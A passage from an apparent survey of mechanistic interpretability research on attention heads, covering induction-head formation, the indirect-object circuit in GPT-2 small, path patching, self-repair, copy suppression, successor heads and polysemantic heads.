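Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE through training. Each has about 1 billion active parameters, and OLMoE sends each token through only some of its MLP weights. At up to ten checkpoints per model, Xu tested every head on sequences of random tokens in which a pair A B appears once and A appears again later. Xu counted a head as an induction head if, at the second A, it gave B at least 50 times as much attention as a typical other position. Pythia 1B had at least three such heads by about 6 billion tokens, OLMo 1B by about 23 billion and OLMoE by about 20 billion,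 all within roughly the first 2% of training. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed earlier.

The number of induction heads then stayed about the same, but the set of heads changed. Xu compared the heads present when induction first appeared with those in the finished model, and only about a third of all these heads were in both groups. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads at first gave the correct token more than 150 times as much attention as a typical position, but by the end they gave it at most 3 times as much. In OLMo, no heads stopped being induction heads, and the set changed only because other heads became induction heads later.

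Heads that lost the attention pattern didn't always stop helping the model continue repeated sequences. Pythia's three departing heads came to attend mainly to the first token. Removing them early in training had lowered accuracy on the repeated sequences by 10.2 percentage points, but removing them from the finished model didn't lower it at all. One of OLMoE's departing heads began to attend from a token to its earlier copy, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, a large drop because the finished model got only 4–5% of these sequences right. A single comparison would be unreliable at such low accuracy, so Xu compared each result with several random ablations in the same layers. However, each model comes from only one training run, and another run might differ in which heads change in each way.

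Xu's test also has no category for FV heads. A head that attends to the first token on random sequences might still be useful in a prompt with real examples, so the Pythia heads may have switched from induction to another function.

Previous-token heads can also have the right attention pattern before they have a function. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) reports that such heads in Pythia already attended to the previous token after about 1 billion training tokens, but didn't yet contribute to the behaviour being tested. This may be because no other part of the model was using their output yet. In Xu's measurements at about the same point, the head that would become Pythia's strongest induction head gave the correct token only 4 times the typical attention, compared with 172 times at 6.3 billion tokens.

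Searching for heads by their induction attention pattern can also miss parts of the circuit. In OLMoE, Xu found a head that never showed this pattern and always attended to earlier copies of the current token. Removing it lowered performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads in the same layer. Xu considers finding the earlier copy to be one step of induction. The simple two-layer circuit doesn't include this step, but the version in GPT-2 does, so larger models may combine more than one method.

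*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the weights. It groups heads by how strongly they connect to each other, without running the model on any text, and then removes the whole group that contains most of the induction heads. It measures the effect on prompts that contain the same block of random tokens twice, recording how much better the model predicts the second copy. Removing the five heads that behave like induction heads eliminated 60.8% of this improvement. Removing the whole group eliminated virtually all of it, although removing most of the other members individually had almost no effect. The result held in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger models, the group can include more than half the heads in a layer, so it shows where induction takes place but doesn't separate the heads that perform induction from those that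 only connect to them.

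## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small

Induction heads continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", a task that requires more than copying. The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They explained how the model, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, arrives at this answer through a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these are induction heads that serve an unusual function. Researchers using newer methods have since revised parts of this explanation.

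A simple way to solve the task is to list the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To see whether GPT-2 small does something like this, Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates, using names from a list of 100 and putting the two names in either order. They measured the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and found an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences, but its average probability was only 49% because the model also assigns some probability to words that aren't names. The logit difference ignores those words, so it measures how the model chooses between the two names, not how it predicts that a name should come next.

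### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching locates the information that a model uses for a task. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Take the sentence above as the clean prompt. For the corrupted prompt, change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the right answer becomes "John". Suppose the logit difference, still Mary's logit minus John's, is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. Now run the corrupted prompt again, but give one head the output it had on the clean prompt. If the logit difference rises to 0, the patch has restored half of the effect:

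$$\frac{0 - (-3)}{3 - (-3)} = 0.5$$

So this head's output carries information about which name is repeated, and the model uses it. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to test whether the information is necessary for the model's answer. The first version tests whether it is enough to change the answer. Neither version shows how the head affects the answer. It might raise the logit of "Mary" directly or change where several later heads attend.

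Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate such routes. They choose a sender, which is one head, and a receiver, which is either the final residual stream or the queries, keys or values of certain later heads. The second prompt has the same wording but three unrelated names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Chris gave a drink to", so no name repeats. The method then takes four runs:

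1. Run the original prompt and save every head's output.
2. Do the same for the prompt with three names.
3. Run the original prompt with every head frozen at its saved output, except the sender, which gets its output from the three-name prompt. The MLPs recompute as usual. Save the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt again with the receiver set to that value, and let everything after it recompute.

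Because the other heads stay frozen in the third run, the sender can affect the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs. The change in the logit difference in the last run shows how much that connection matters.

Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. When the final residual stream was the receiver, only a few late heads had a large effect. Three of them raised the logit difference and two lowered it. They then used the queries of the three helpful heads as the receiver and found four earlier heads that mattered. Patching into the values of those four led to four more heads, two of which were induction heads. Patching into the keys of the induction heads led to two previous-token heads.

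### What each head reads and writes

The table lists the classes in the order the model computes them, with the words each class involves in the Mary and John sentence. In a label like 9.6, 9 is the layer and 6 is the head, both counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Where it acts | Where it mainly attends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
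| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies |

The previous-token heads record "John" at "went", so the induction heads attend from the second "John" to "went". In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output as a sign that the name has occurred before, and where. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the output encodes this.

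The duplicate-token heads provide similar information without help from an earlier head, by attending directly from the second "John" to the first. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 also attend to earlier copies in sequences of random tokens, which suggests that this is their general function. Head 0.10 instead attends mostly to the current token, except when that token is a repeated name.

The S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the end of the sentence. They put about half of their attention from "to" on the second "John" and write information from it into the vector from which the name-mover heads compute their queries. This is value composition followed by query composition. When Wang and colleagues patched this connection, the name-movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues say they don't understand why the S-inhibition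 heads attend to the second "John", though heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 contribute through their keys.

The S-inhibition heads could be sending either of two messages: avoid the name "John", or avoid the place where "John" first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Swapping the first two names, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the repeated name the same. Reversing only the position signal took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Reversing only the name signal lowered it to 1.77. Across six combinations, a simple sum fits the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

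$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\, S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\, S_{\text{tok}}$$

$S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for a reversed one. $S_{\text{tok}}$ works the same way for the name signal, and is 0 when the name is unrelated. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. The position signal comes mostly from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position signal in these heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing only the name in the same outputs had less than 8%.

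The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and copy it to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name and multiplied it by a head's $W_{OV}$ and by the unembedding matrix. The same name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time for all three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name-movers attend to the same places but lower the logit of the name there. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being overconfident. On ordinary text, such heads suppress tokens that earlier components already predict.

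The circuit contains only attention heads, but the MLPs also affect the model's output. Removing the first MLP reverses the sign of the logit difference. Removing any other single MLP has little effect, but removing all the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore explain how the relevant information moves between words, but not most of the processing at each word.

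### Is this the whole circuit?

Wang and colleagues test their circuit in three ways. In each test, they remove heads by mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over three-name sentences from the same template. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps the grammar. $F(M)$ is the average logit difference of the whole model, and $F(C)$ is that of the circuit alone, with everything else except the MLPs ablated.

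Faithfulness requires the circuit's score, $F(C)$, to be close to the full model's score, $F(M)$. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's score of 3.56. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so a close match on the final score is weak evidence that a list of heads is complete. Later work raises further doubts about such scores.

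Completeness is stricter. Suppose a model has two identical circuits in parallel, and either one is enough to give the right answer. One of them alone would be perfectly faithful, but the explanation would miss half of the mechanism. To catch this, the test removes the same set of heads $K$ from both the circuit and the full model and compares what is left:

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

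This gap should be small for every $K$. It was small when Wang and colleagues chose $K$ at random or removed a whole class of heads. When they searched for sets that made the gap large, they found one with a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets from this search mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what the circuit was missing.

Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least some situation. For instance, when the other three S-inhibition heads had already been removed, removing head 8.10 lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but some had effects of only about 1% of the original logit difference. The test is also easy to pass, because the researchers could choose which other heads to remove for each head they tested.

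The circuit helped predict a failure. If the model picks the name that isn't repeated, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. They point out that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

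### Backup heads and self-repair

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name-movers at once. The name-movers seem to produce the answer, yet removing them reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other late heads had changed their output. Some that had barely affected the answer now copied "Mary", and the negative name-movers suppressed it less. One negative name-mover, 10.7, even began to favour it. Wang and colleagues classified the eight strongest new contributors as backup name-movers. Four of these behave much like ordinary name-movers, and the other four vary in their behaviour.

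They suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, was the cause. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout may contribute to self-repair in GPT-2, but models can develop it without dropout.

McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to a token's logit, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let later layers respond. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. On prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, later components made up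 for part of the loss. This compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it made up for about 70% of the loss.

Part of this recovery came from a later attention layer that raised the right answer's logit more than before. The rest came from MLPs that normally lower the logit of the leading answer. When an attention layer no longer raised that logit, these MLPs lowered it less. This effect doesn't require a mechanism for detecting damage. If one component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3.

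These experiments removed whole attention layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. Self-repair occurred for many late heads, though the amount varied widely from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

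Some of the repair needs no response from any head or MLP. Before the unembedding, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so this divisor shrinks from $S$ to $S'$ and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head with nothing after it, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

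where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

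MLP neurons provide some of the remaining compensation for a removed head, and often only a few of them matter on a given token. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ between prompts, so researchers can't simply switch off a fixed set.

"Backup" may also be the wrong term, because Rushing and Nanda report that the backup name-movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text, with nothing ablated. The backup heads also started copying when they received the residual stream that the name-movers normally read. Perhaps several heads respond to the same signal that a name should come next, and the first to respond also cancels it. This idea doesn't fit every head, since other heads don't seem to compensate in this way when previous-token or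 induction heads are ablated.

A small effect from a single ablation is therefore poor evidence that a head is unimportant, because other components may have compensated for its removal. Path patching avoids much of this problem by freezing the other heads, although the MLPs can still respond. This is how it identified the name-movers even though removing them barely changed the answer. Rushing and Nanda also recommend freezing the normalisation and avoiding ablation to zero, which changes the length of the stream most. They think self-repair is a smaller problem for finding circuits than for measuring heads. A few heads usually matter far more than the others, so they stand out even when an ablation understates their effect, but borderline heads are easier to misclassify.

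Direct effects can also mislead, even without an intervention. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers write during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed the one before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The next layer may therefore undo part of what a head has just written. This reversal was absent in GPT-2, so it doesn't explain that model's backup heads, but it complicates similar studies of newer models.

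### What the position signal contains

Wang and colleagues didn't determine what the position signal was. Adding words to the start of a sentence didn't weaken it, so it couldn't be the absolute position of "John". They guessed that it was the distance between the two occurrences of the name.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated this question by training an SAE for each attention layer. Each SAE was trained on the concatenated mixtures of values from all 12 heads, before $W_O$ combines them. Each feature therefore divides into 12 pieces, one per head, and the norm of a piece indicates how much that head contributes to the feature.

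In layer 5, three features mattered most at the second "John", and all three came mainly from induction head 5.5. One was active when the repeated name had first appeared after "and", as in "Mary and John", and the other two when it had appeared before "and", as in "John and Mary". The head's attention pattern looks like induction in both cases, so it doesn't show this difference.

The researchers then tested the idea without the SAEs. They replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had different names and extra text, both at the start and between the two occurrences of the repeated name. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept about 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43%. Distance can't be the main signal,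 since changing it had so little effect. The model must also have some way to order the names that doesn't depend on "and", because 43% is well above zero.

This finding also changes the account of the S-inhibition heads, which sometimes work by directing attention to the right name instead of away from the wrong one. Kissane and colleagues followed the layer 5 features through head 8.6 into the queries of name-mover 9.9, and split the resulting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. Eight pairs explained 62% of the variation in this part of the score across 100 prompts. On the key side, the important features marked a name that follows "and". The pairs lowered that name's score in "Mary and John" sentences, where it is John, the wrong answer, and raised it in "John and Mary" sentences, where it is Mary, the right one.

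The SAEs could show only part of the circuit. When the researchers replaced the real outputs with SAE reconstructions, those for layers 1 to 6 preserved the logit difference. Those for layers 0, 7 and 8 lowered it noticeably, and those for the last layers distorted the predictions. The affected layers contain most of the duplicate-token heads, the S-inhibition heads and the name-movers.

### Channels between heads

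Another group of methods looks for the signals between heads in the weights. A singular value decomposition splits any $W_{QK}$ into a sum of simple terms, which also splits the attention score:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad x_d^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_k \sigma_k\, (u_k \cdot x_d)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

Each term has the same form as the invented verb-and-noun head from the first section, with $u_k$ as the verb direction and $v_k$ as the noun direction. The $u_k$ are at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_k$. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 such pairs, and each is a channel through which earlier components could affect where the head attends.

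Every matrix has such a decomposition, so its directions need not correspond to features the model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, studied when they do. They trained a toy model that learned its features and one attention head together. When the head had to attend wherever one feature appeared in the query token and another in the key token, the top pair of singular vectors aligned with those two features. Singular vectors also aligned with features when there were 20 pairs of features in a 50-dimensional space. They proved that, for a single pair, the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions and approximate if the features overlap only a little.

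In the toy model, the features the head used also became orthogonal to the others, which allowed several of them to match singular vectors at once. A real head may have to use features that overlap because other parts of the model depend on that overlap. If features align with singular vectors, only a few channels should account for a head's attention to any given pair of tokens, and the researchers found evidence for this in GPT-2 and Pythia.

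Attention-causal communication (ACC) uses these channels to trace circuits. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) describe an improved version, ACC++, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. ACC++ starts with a head that attends strongly from one token to another and identifies the earlier outputs that caused this. It projects each earlier component's output at the destination onto each $u_k$, giving one candidate signal per component and channel. It estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, then removes candidates one at a time, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates become the connections in the circuit. The same procedure with the $v_k$ finds the connections on the source side, and repeating it for earlier heads extends the circuit backwards.

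The original ACC chose components and channels separately and used a linear approximation to the softmax. ACC++ uses the actual softmax, so a signal counts only if it raises the chosen token's score relative to the others. On indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, this reduced the average circuit from 639 connections to 154. ACC++ needs only one run of the model on one prompt, so it can produce a separate circuit for each sentence, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over hundreds of sentences.

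In GPT-2 small, the separate circuits fell into two clear groups, one for each order of the names. The groups shared many signals, but those received by name-mover 9.9 differed greatly between them. In a sentence about Jack and Kelly where "Kelly" was the answer, four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to", so 9.9 attended to "Kelly". When the answer came first in the pair, 9.9 relied on more general cues about repeated or parallel structure. These results agree with what the SAEs showed about "and", even though ACC++ uses no SAE.

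The split varies between models. Circuits in Pythia-160M grouped more by the wording of the template than by the order of the names. In a multilingual model, the same components handled English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. The heads can therefore stay the same while the information passing between them changes, which Wang and colleagues' averages would not have revealed.

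ACC++ explains attention, so it doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal. Its threshold is also a rule of thumb. Language models both wrote and judged the descriptions of the signals. By that test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that fitted better than chance, which is a fairly weak standard.

### The same circuit from the weights, and a smaller one

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, divided the weight matrices themselves into small pieces. Their method approximates the output of a matrix $W$ for an input $x$ as

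$$Wx \approx \sum_c g_c\,(v_c \cdot x)\, u_c$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. The gate $g_c$ is 1 if the piece is active on the current token and 0 otherwise. Unlike singular vectors, these directions don't have to be at right angles. The gates come from an SAE-like network that must also reproduce the model's internal vectors, so every piece is tied to a feature. Two pieces in different heads get a high connection score if the direction one writes lines up with the direction the other reads and both are active on the same tokens.

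In GPT-2 small, the method found pieces of heads for duplicate detection, induction, S-inhibition and name-moving without training on any labels from the circuit. For example, one piece of head 3.0 signals a duplicate name and one piece of head 5.5 carries out induction, and both feed head 8.6. This supports Wang and colleagues' account of how the heads connect, but the evidence is not fully independent, because Cao and colleagues already knew which heads and functions to look for. They used the circuit partly to check that their method works.

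None of these studies shows that the task requires so many heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on this task alone. Each input consisted of a start marker, three names (two of them the same), and an end marker, where the model had to output the name that wasn't repeated. With six possible names, there were only 60 different inputs. A one-layer model with one head narrowed the answer to the two names in the prompt but gave each a probability of about one half. A one-layer model with two heads and no MLPs got every input right.

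The first head attended to the first two names and raised both. The second head's output pointed roughly along the right name minus the wrong one. Added together, the two outputs mostly cancel the wrong name:

$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

Adhikari also reports that the second head attends to the third name and to whichever of the first two isn't repeated. That pattern is an average over many inputs, and it can't work as a general rule for finding the repeated name. In a one-layer model, each name's key depends only on the name and its position, so the ratio of the attention weights on the first two names is the same whichever of them is repeated.

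The model doesn't need such a rule, because the third name is always the wrong answer and always in the same place. A head could attend to that position and lower the logit of the name there. Without position information, the same architecture reached only about 70% accuracy. GPT-2 can't use this shortcut, because the repeated name can appear at different places in a sentence. It also has to predict all kinds of other text with the same heads. Adhikari suggests that GPT-2's circuit is so large because the model learned many tasks at once. Training the small model on varied sentences, and then on other tasks as well, would help show whether the variety of sentences or the number of tasks matters more.

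## What single heads do across ordinary text

Researchers named the heads in the indirect-object circuit for what they do in one kind of sentence. A head can do something different in other text, or its role in the test sentences may be a special case of a broader one. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is called a negative name-mover because it lowers the logit of the correct name in the indirect-object task. In repeated sequences of random tokens, it lowers the logit that an induction head would raise. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained both behaviours with a single mechanism and measured how much of the head's effect on ordinary text that mechanism accounts for.

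### Copy suppression in head 10.7

In the prompt "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", which has already appeared in the text. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the logit of "love". This leaves more probability for other words, including the correct one, "war". In the indirect-object task, the head suppresses "Mary" because the name-movers predict it, even though "Mary" is correct.

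McDougall and colleagues checked how common copy suppression is in OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of tokens where the head had the greatest effect, which account for half of its benefit to the model. They measured the model's predictions just before the head with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model. A case counted as copy suppression if one of the two tokens with the most attention was both among the model's ten strongest predictions at that point and among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most. 80% of the sampled cases met this definition.

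The mechanism is also visible in the weights. Later layers of GPT-2 small rely more on the first MLP's output for a token than on the token's raw embedding, so McDougall and colleagues used this version of the OV table:

$$W_U W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Each column gives the effect of attending to one token. For 84.7% of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that fall most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78% of the time.

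For the QK circuit, the researchers replaced $W_{OV}$ with $W_{QK}$. The query side of this table then consists of unembedding vectors, which represent tokens the model is about to predict. For 95.7% of tokens, a prediction of that token matches an earlier copy of it better than it matches any other token. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that attends to copies of the current token might also pass this test. To rule that out, they put vectors for the current token on the query side instead, and the match became much weaker.

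### How much of the head's effect this explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, they kept what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts there, and replaced the rest with averages. They then reduced each vector they had kept to the part that lowers the logit of its source token.

They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It is zero when they are identical. With $\bar D$ for the average divergence,

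$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{\bar D_{\text{whole head averaged out}}}$$

Keeping only copy suppression preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. If averaging out the whole head gave a divergence of 0.1, for instance, keeping only copy suppression would leave about 0.023. Limiting only where the head reads preserves 95.2% of the effect, while limiting only what it writes preserves 81.1%. Part of the second loss probably comes from related words. When the head attends to "prisons", for example, it may lower the logit of "prison" even more than that of "prisons".

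The ablation that gave the 76.9% figure also preserves more than half the effect of many other late heads, though none scores as high as head 10.7. It also keeps the head's real attention weights on the remaining tokens. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed each attention score using only the part of the query that points along that token's unembedding vector, and the share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% when they allowed for related words and fitted a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary. Something else in the query therefore helps determine where the head attends, but they could not identify it. Copy suppression also explains only 45% when the measure is the absolute change in loss on each token.

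Copy suppression is therefore well supported as the head's main role, but it doesn't predict exactly when or how strongly the head acts. Copy suppression may help the model by reducing overconfidence. Without the head's direct effect, GPT-2 small went from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues caution that this could be a side effect rather than the reason the head formed.

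Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair in the indirect-object circuit. When the name-movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the two negative heads suppress that prediction less. They supply 39% of the compensation from later heads. The backup heads normally attend less to a name that the name-movers are already copying, but unlike the negative heads, they depend little on the unembedding direction that drives copy suppression.

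### Successor heads

The weights of successor heads are just as easy to read, but they reveal less of what the heads do. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that raise the score of the next item in a familiar sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" or "3" after "2". The paper looks for these heads in the same kind of OV table, restricted to eight sets of tokens that include numbers, days, months and letters. A head counts as a successor head if, for more than half of the tokens, it raises the successor's score more than that of any other item in the set. Such heads appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, though not in every model (GPT-2 Large has none).

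To find out how the increment works, Gould and colleagues trained an SAE on the first MLP's outputs in Pythia-1.4B. They found ten features that correspond to last digits. The feature for 2, for example, is active on "2", "32", "February" and "second". When they subtracted the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and added the feature for 7, the head favoured "eighth". When the new digit was larger than the old one, edits like this worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. When it was smaller, they mostly failed, because the head favours later items in a sequence over earlier ones. The ten features don't capture this bias or explain how the head handles days or letters.

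Gould and colleagues then examined Pythia's strongest successor head, 12.0, on 128 random passages from the model's training data. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average and looked for tokens where this raised the loss. Succession accounted for 38% of the head's benefit. The head also completes acronyms, such as "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (", and sometimes copies earlier tokens. It can also raise the logit of an item further along in a sequence, such as "third" when it attends to "first". About 29% of the benefit fitted none of these categories.

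Raising later items may not be a separate behaviour, since the bias in the weights would produce it anyway. Completing acronyms is harder to explain as a form of counting. The shares depend on the method. Succession made up only 27–30% of the benefit when Gould and colleagues included the head's effects through later components.

They also tested the reverse, whether the model relies on this head when it needs to count. In each of 64 prompts with numbered lists, head 12.0 contributed more than any other head to the correct next number or letter. A head can therefore be the model's main component for a task even if that task makes up less than half of what the head does.

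### A head that matches rhymes

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic built to survey a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text. For any head, HeadVis shows the passages where the head attends most strongly and the tokens it most often attends from and to. It can also run QK attribution, which splits an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, and a similar analysis of the OV circuit. The 10 million features come from a relative of the SAE. Luger and colleagues used the tool on four kinds of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024.

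One induction head works on rhymes. In a poem with a line that ends in "dream", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" hasn't appeared before, so a head that matches only identical tokens wouldn't make this match. In the strongest pair of features in the attention score, the query feature represents an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction.

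Olsson and colleagues suggested that some heads in large models apply the induction rule to similar tokens instead of identical ones, and the features show this directly for one head. Luger and colleagues also found induction heads that match words across languages, words with opposite meanings, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and items in the same position in two lists. Induction heads in early layers mostly copy literally, while the looser kinds appear in middle layers, so a search for literal repetition would miss much of what the middle-layer heads do.

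### A head with three unrelated behaviours

The clearest case of a polysemantic head is in an early layer. Luger and colleagues already knew it as one of the heads that track line width, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also joins up the parts of years and long words. Claude's tokenizer splits the years 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours cover most of the examples the researchers looked at.

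Different tokens can produce similar vectors, so the head might still compute all three patterns in the same way. As a first check, Luger and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the pairs of tokens for which the head wrote the largest outputs, collected the queries, keys and outputs, and plotted each set along its first few principal components. In all three plots, the years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters. The researchers had labelled the pairs using simple rules about the tokens, so the labels did not depend on the clusters.

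Clusters only suggest that a head treats groups of queries differently. Suppose half of a head's queries are $(10, 1)$, the other half are $(-10, 1)$, and every key is a multiple of $(0, 1)$. PCA would separate the queries into two clusters, but each key would get the same attention score from both kinds of query. The first few principal components can also miss a real difference if it lies in directions with little variance.

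Another weakness of plotting queries and keys is that their scale is partly arbitrary. Rescaling them could change which directions vary most without changing any attention score. The plot of the outputs doesn't have this problem.

Luger and colleagues describe a more direct test, which nobody has yet run on this head. Researchers would replace the head with three new ones, each responsible for one behaviour, and check whether together they reproduce the original output.

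Even a behaviour that is easy to recognise can have an unexpected limit. When the researchers put different years into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. The attributions had suggested that it handles every year from 1000 to 1999, because they pair a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three digits that follow. The researchers don't explain the cut-off, which neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had revealed.

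### Polysemantic heads without superposition

Single neurons in an MLP also often respond to several unrelated things, but each neuron can write only along one direction. A neuron that is active on both years and line breaks adds a multiple of the same vector $u$ in either case. A later component needs the output of other neurons to distinguish the two, so a polysemantic neuron always involves superposition.

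A head can write in many directions. Suppose a simple head has

$$W_{OV} = u_1 w_1^\top + u_2 w_2^\top$$

where $w_1$ marks years, $w_2$ marks line breaks, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are at right angles. When the head attends to a year, it writes along $u_1$, and when it attends to a line break, it writes along $u_2$. A later component can read either signal from this head without help from any other. A head can therefore have several unrelated behaviours without superposition, as Luger and colleagues point out.

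They haven't established whether this is true of the line-width head. Each of its behaviours might also be spread over several heads, which is called attention superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides attention weights into pieces and reports that these pieces usually span more than one head.

### A head that finds what to repeat

The answer-selection head, from a middle layer, shows the opposite pattern. Earlier work at Anthropic found that it picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages where it attends most strongly contains such a question. PCA gives one continuous cloud with no clusters.

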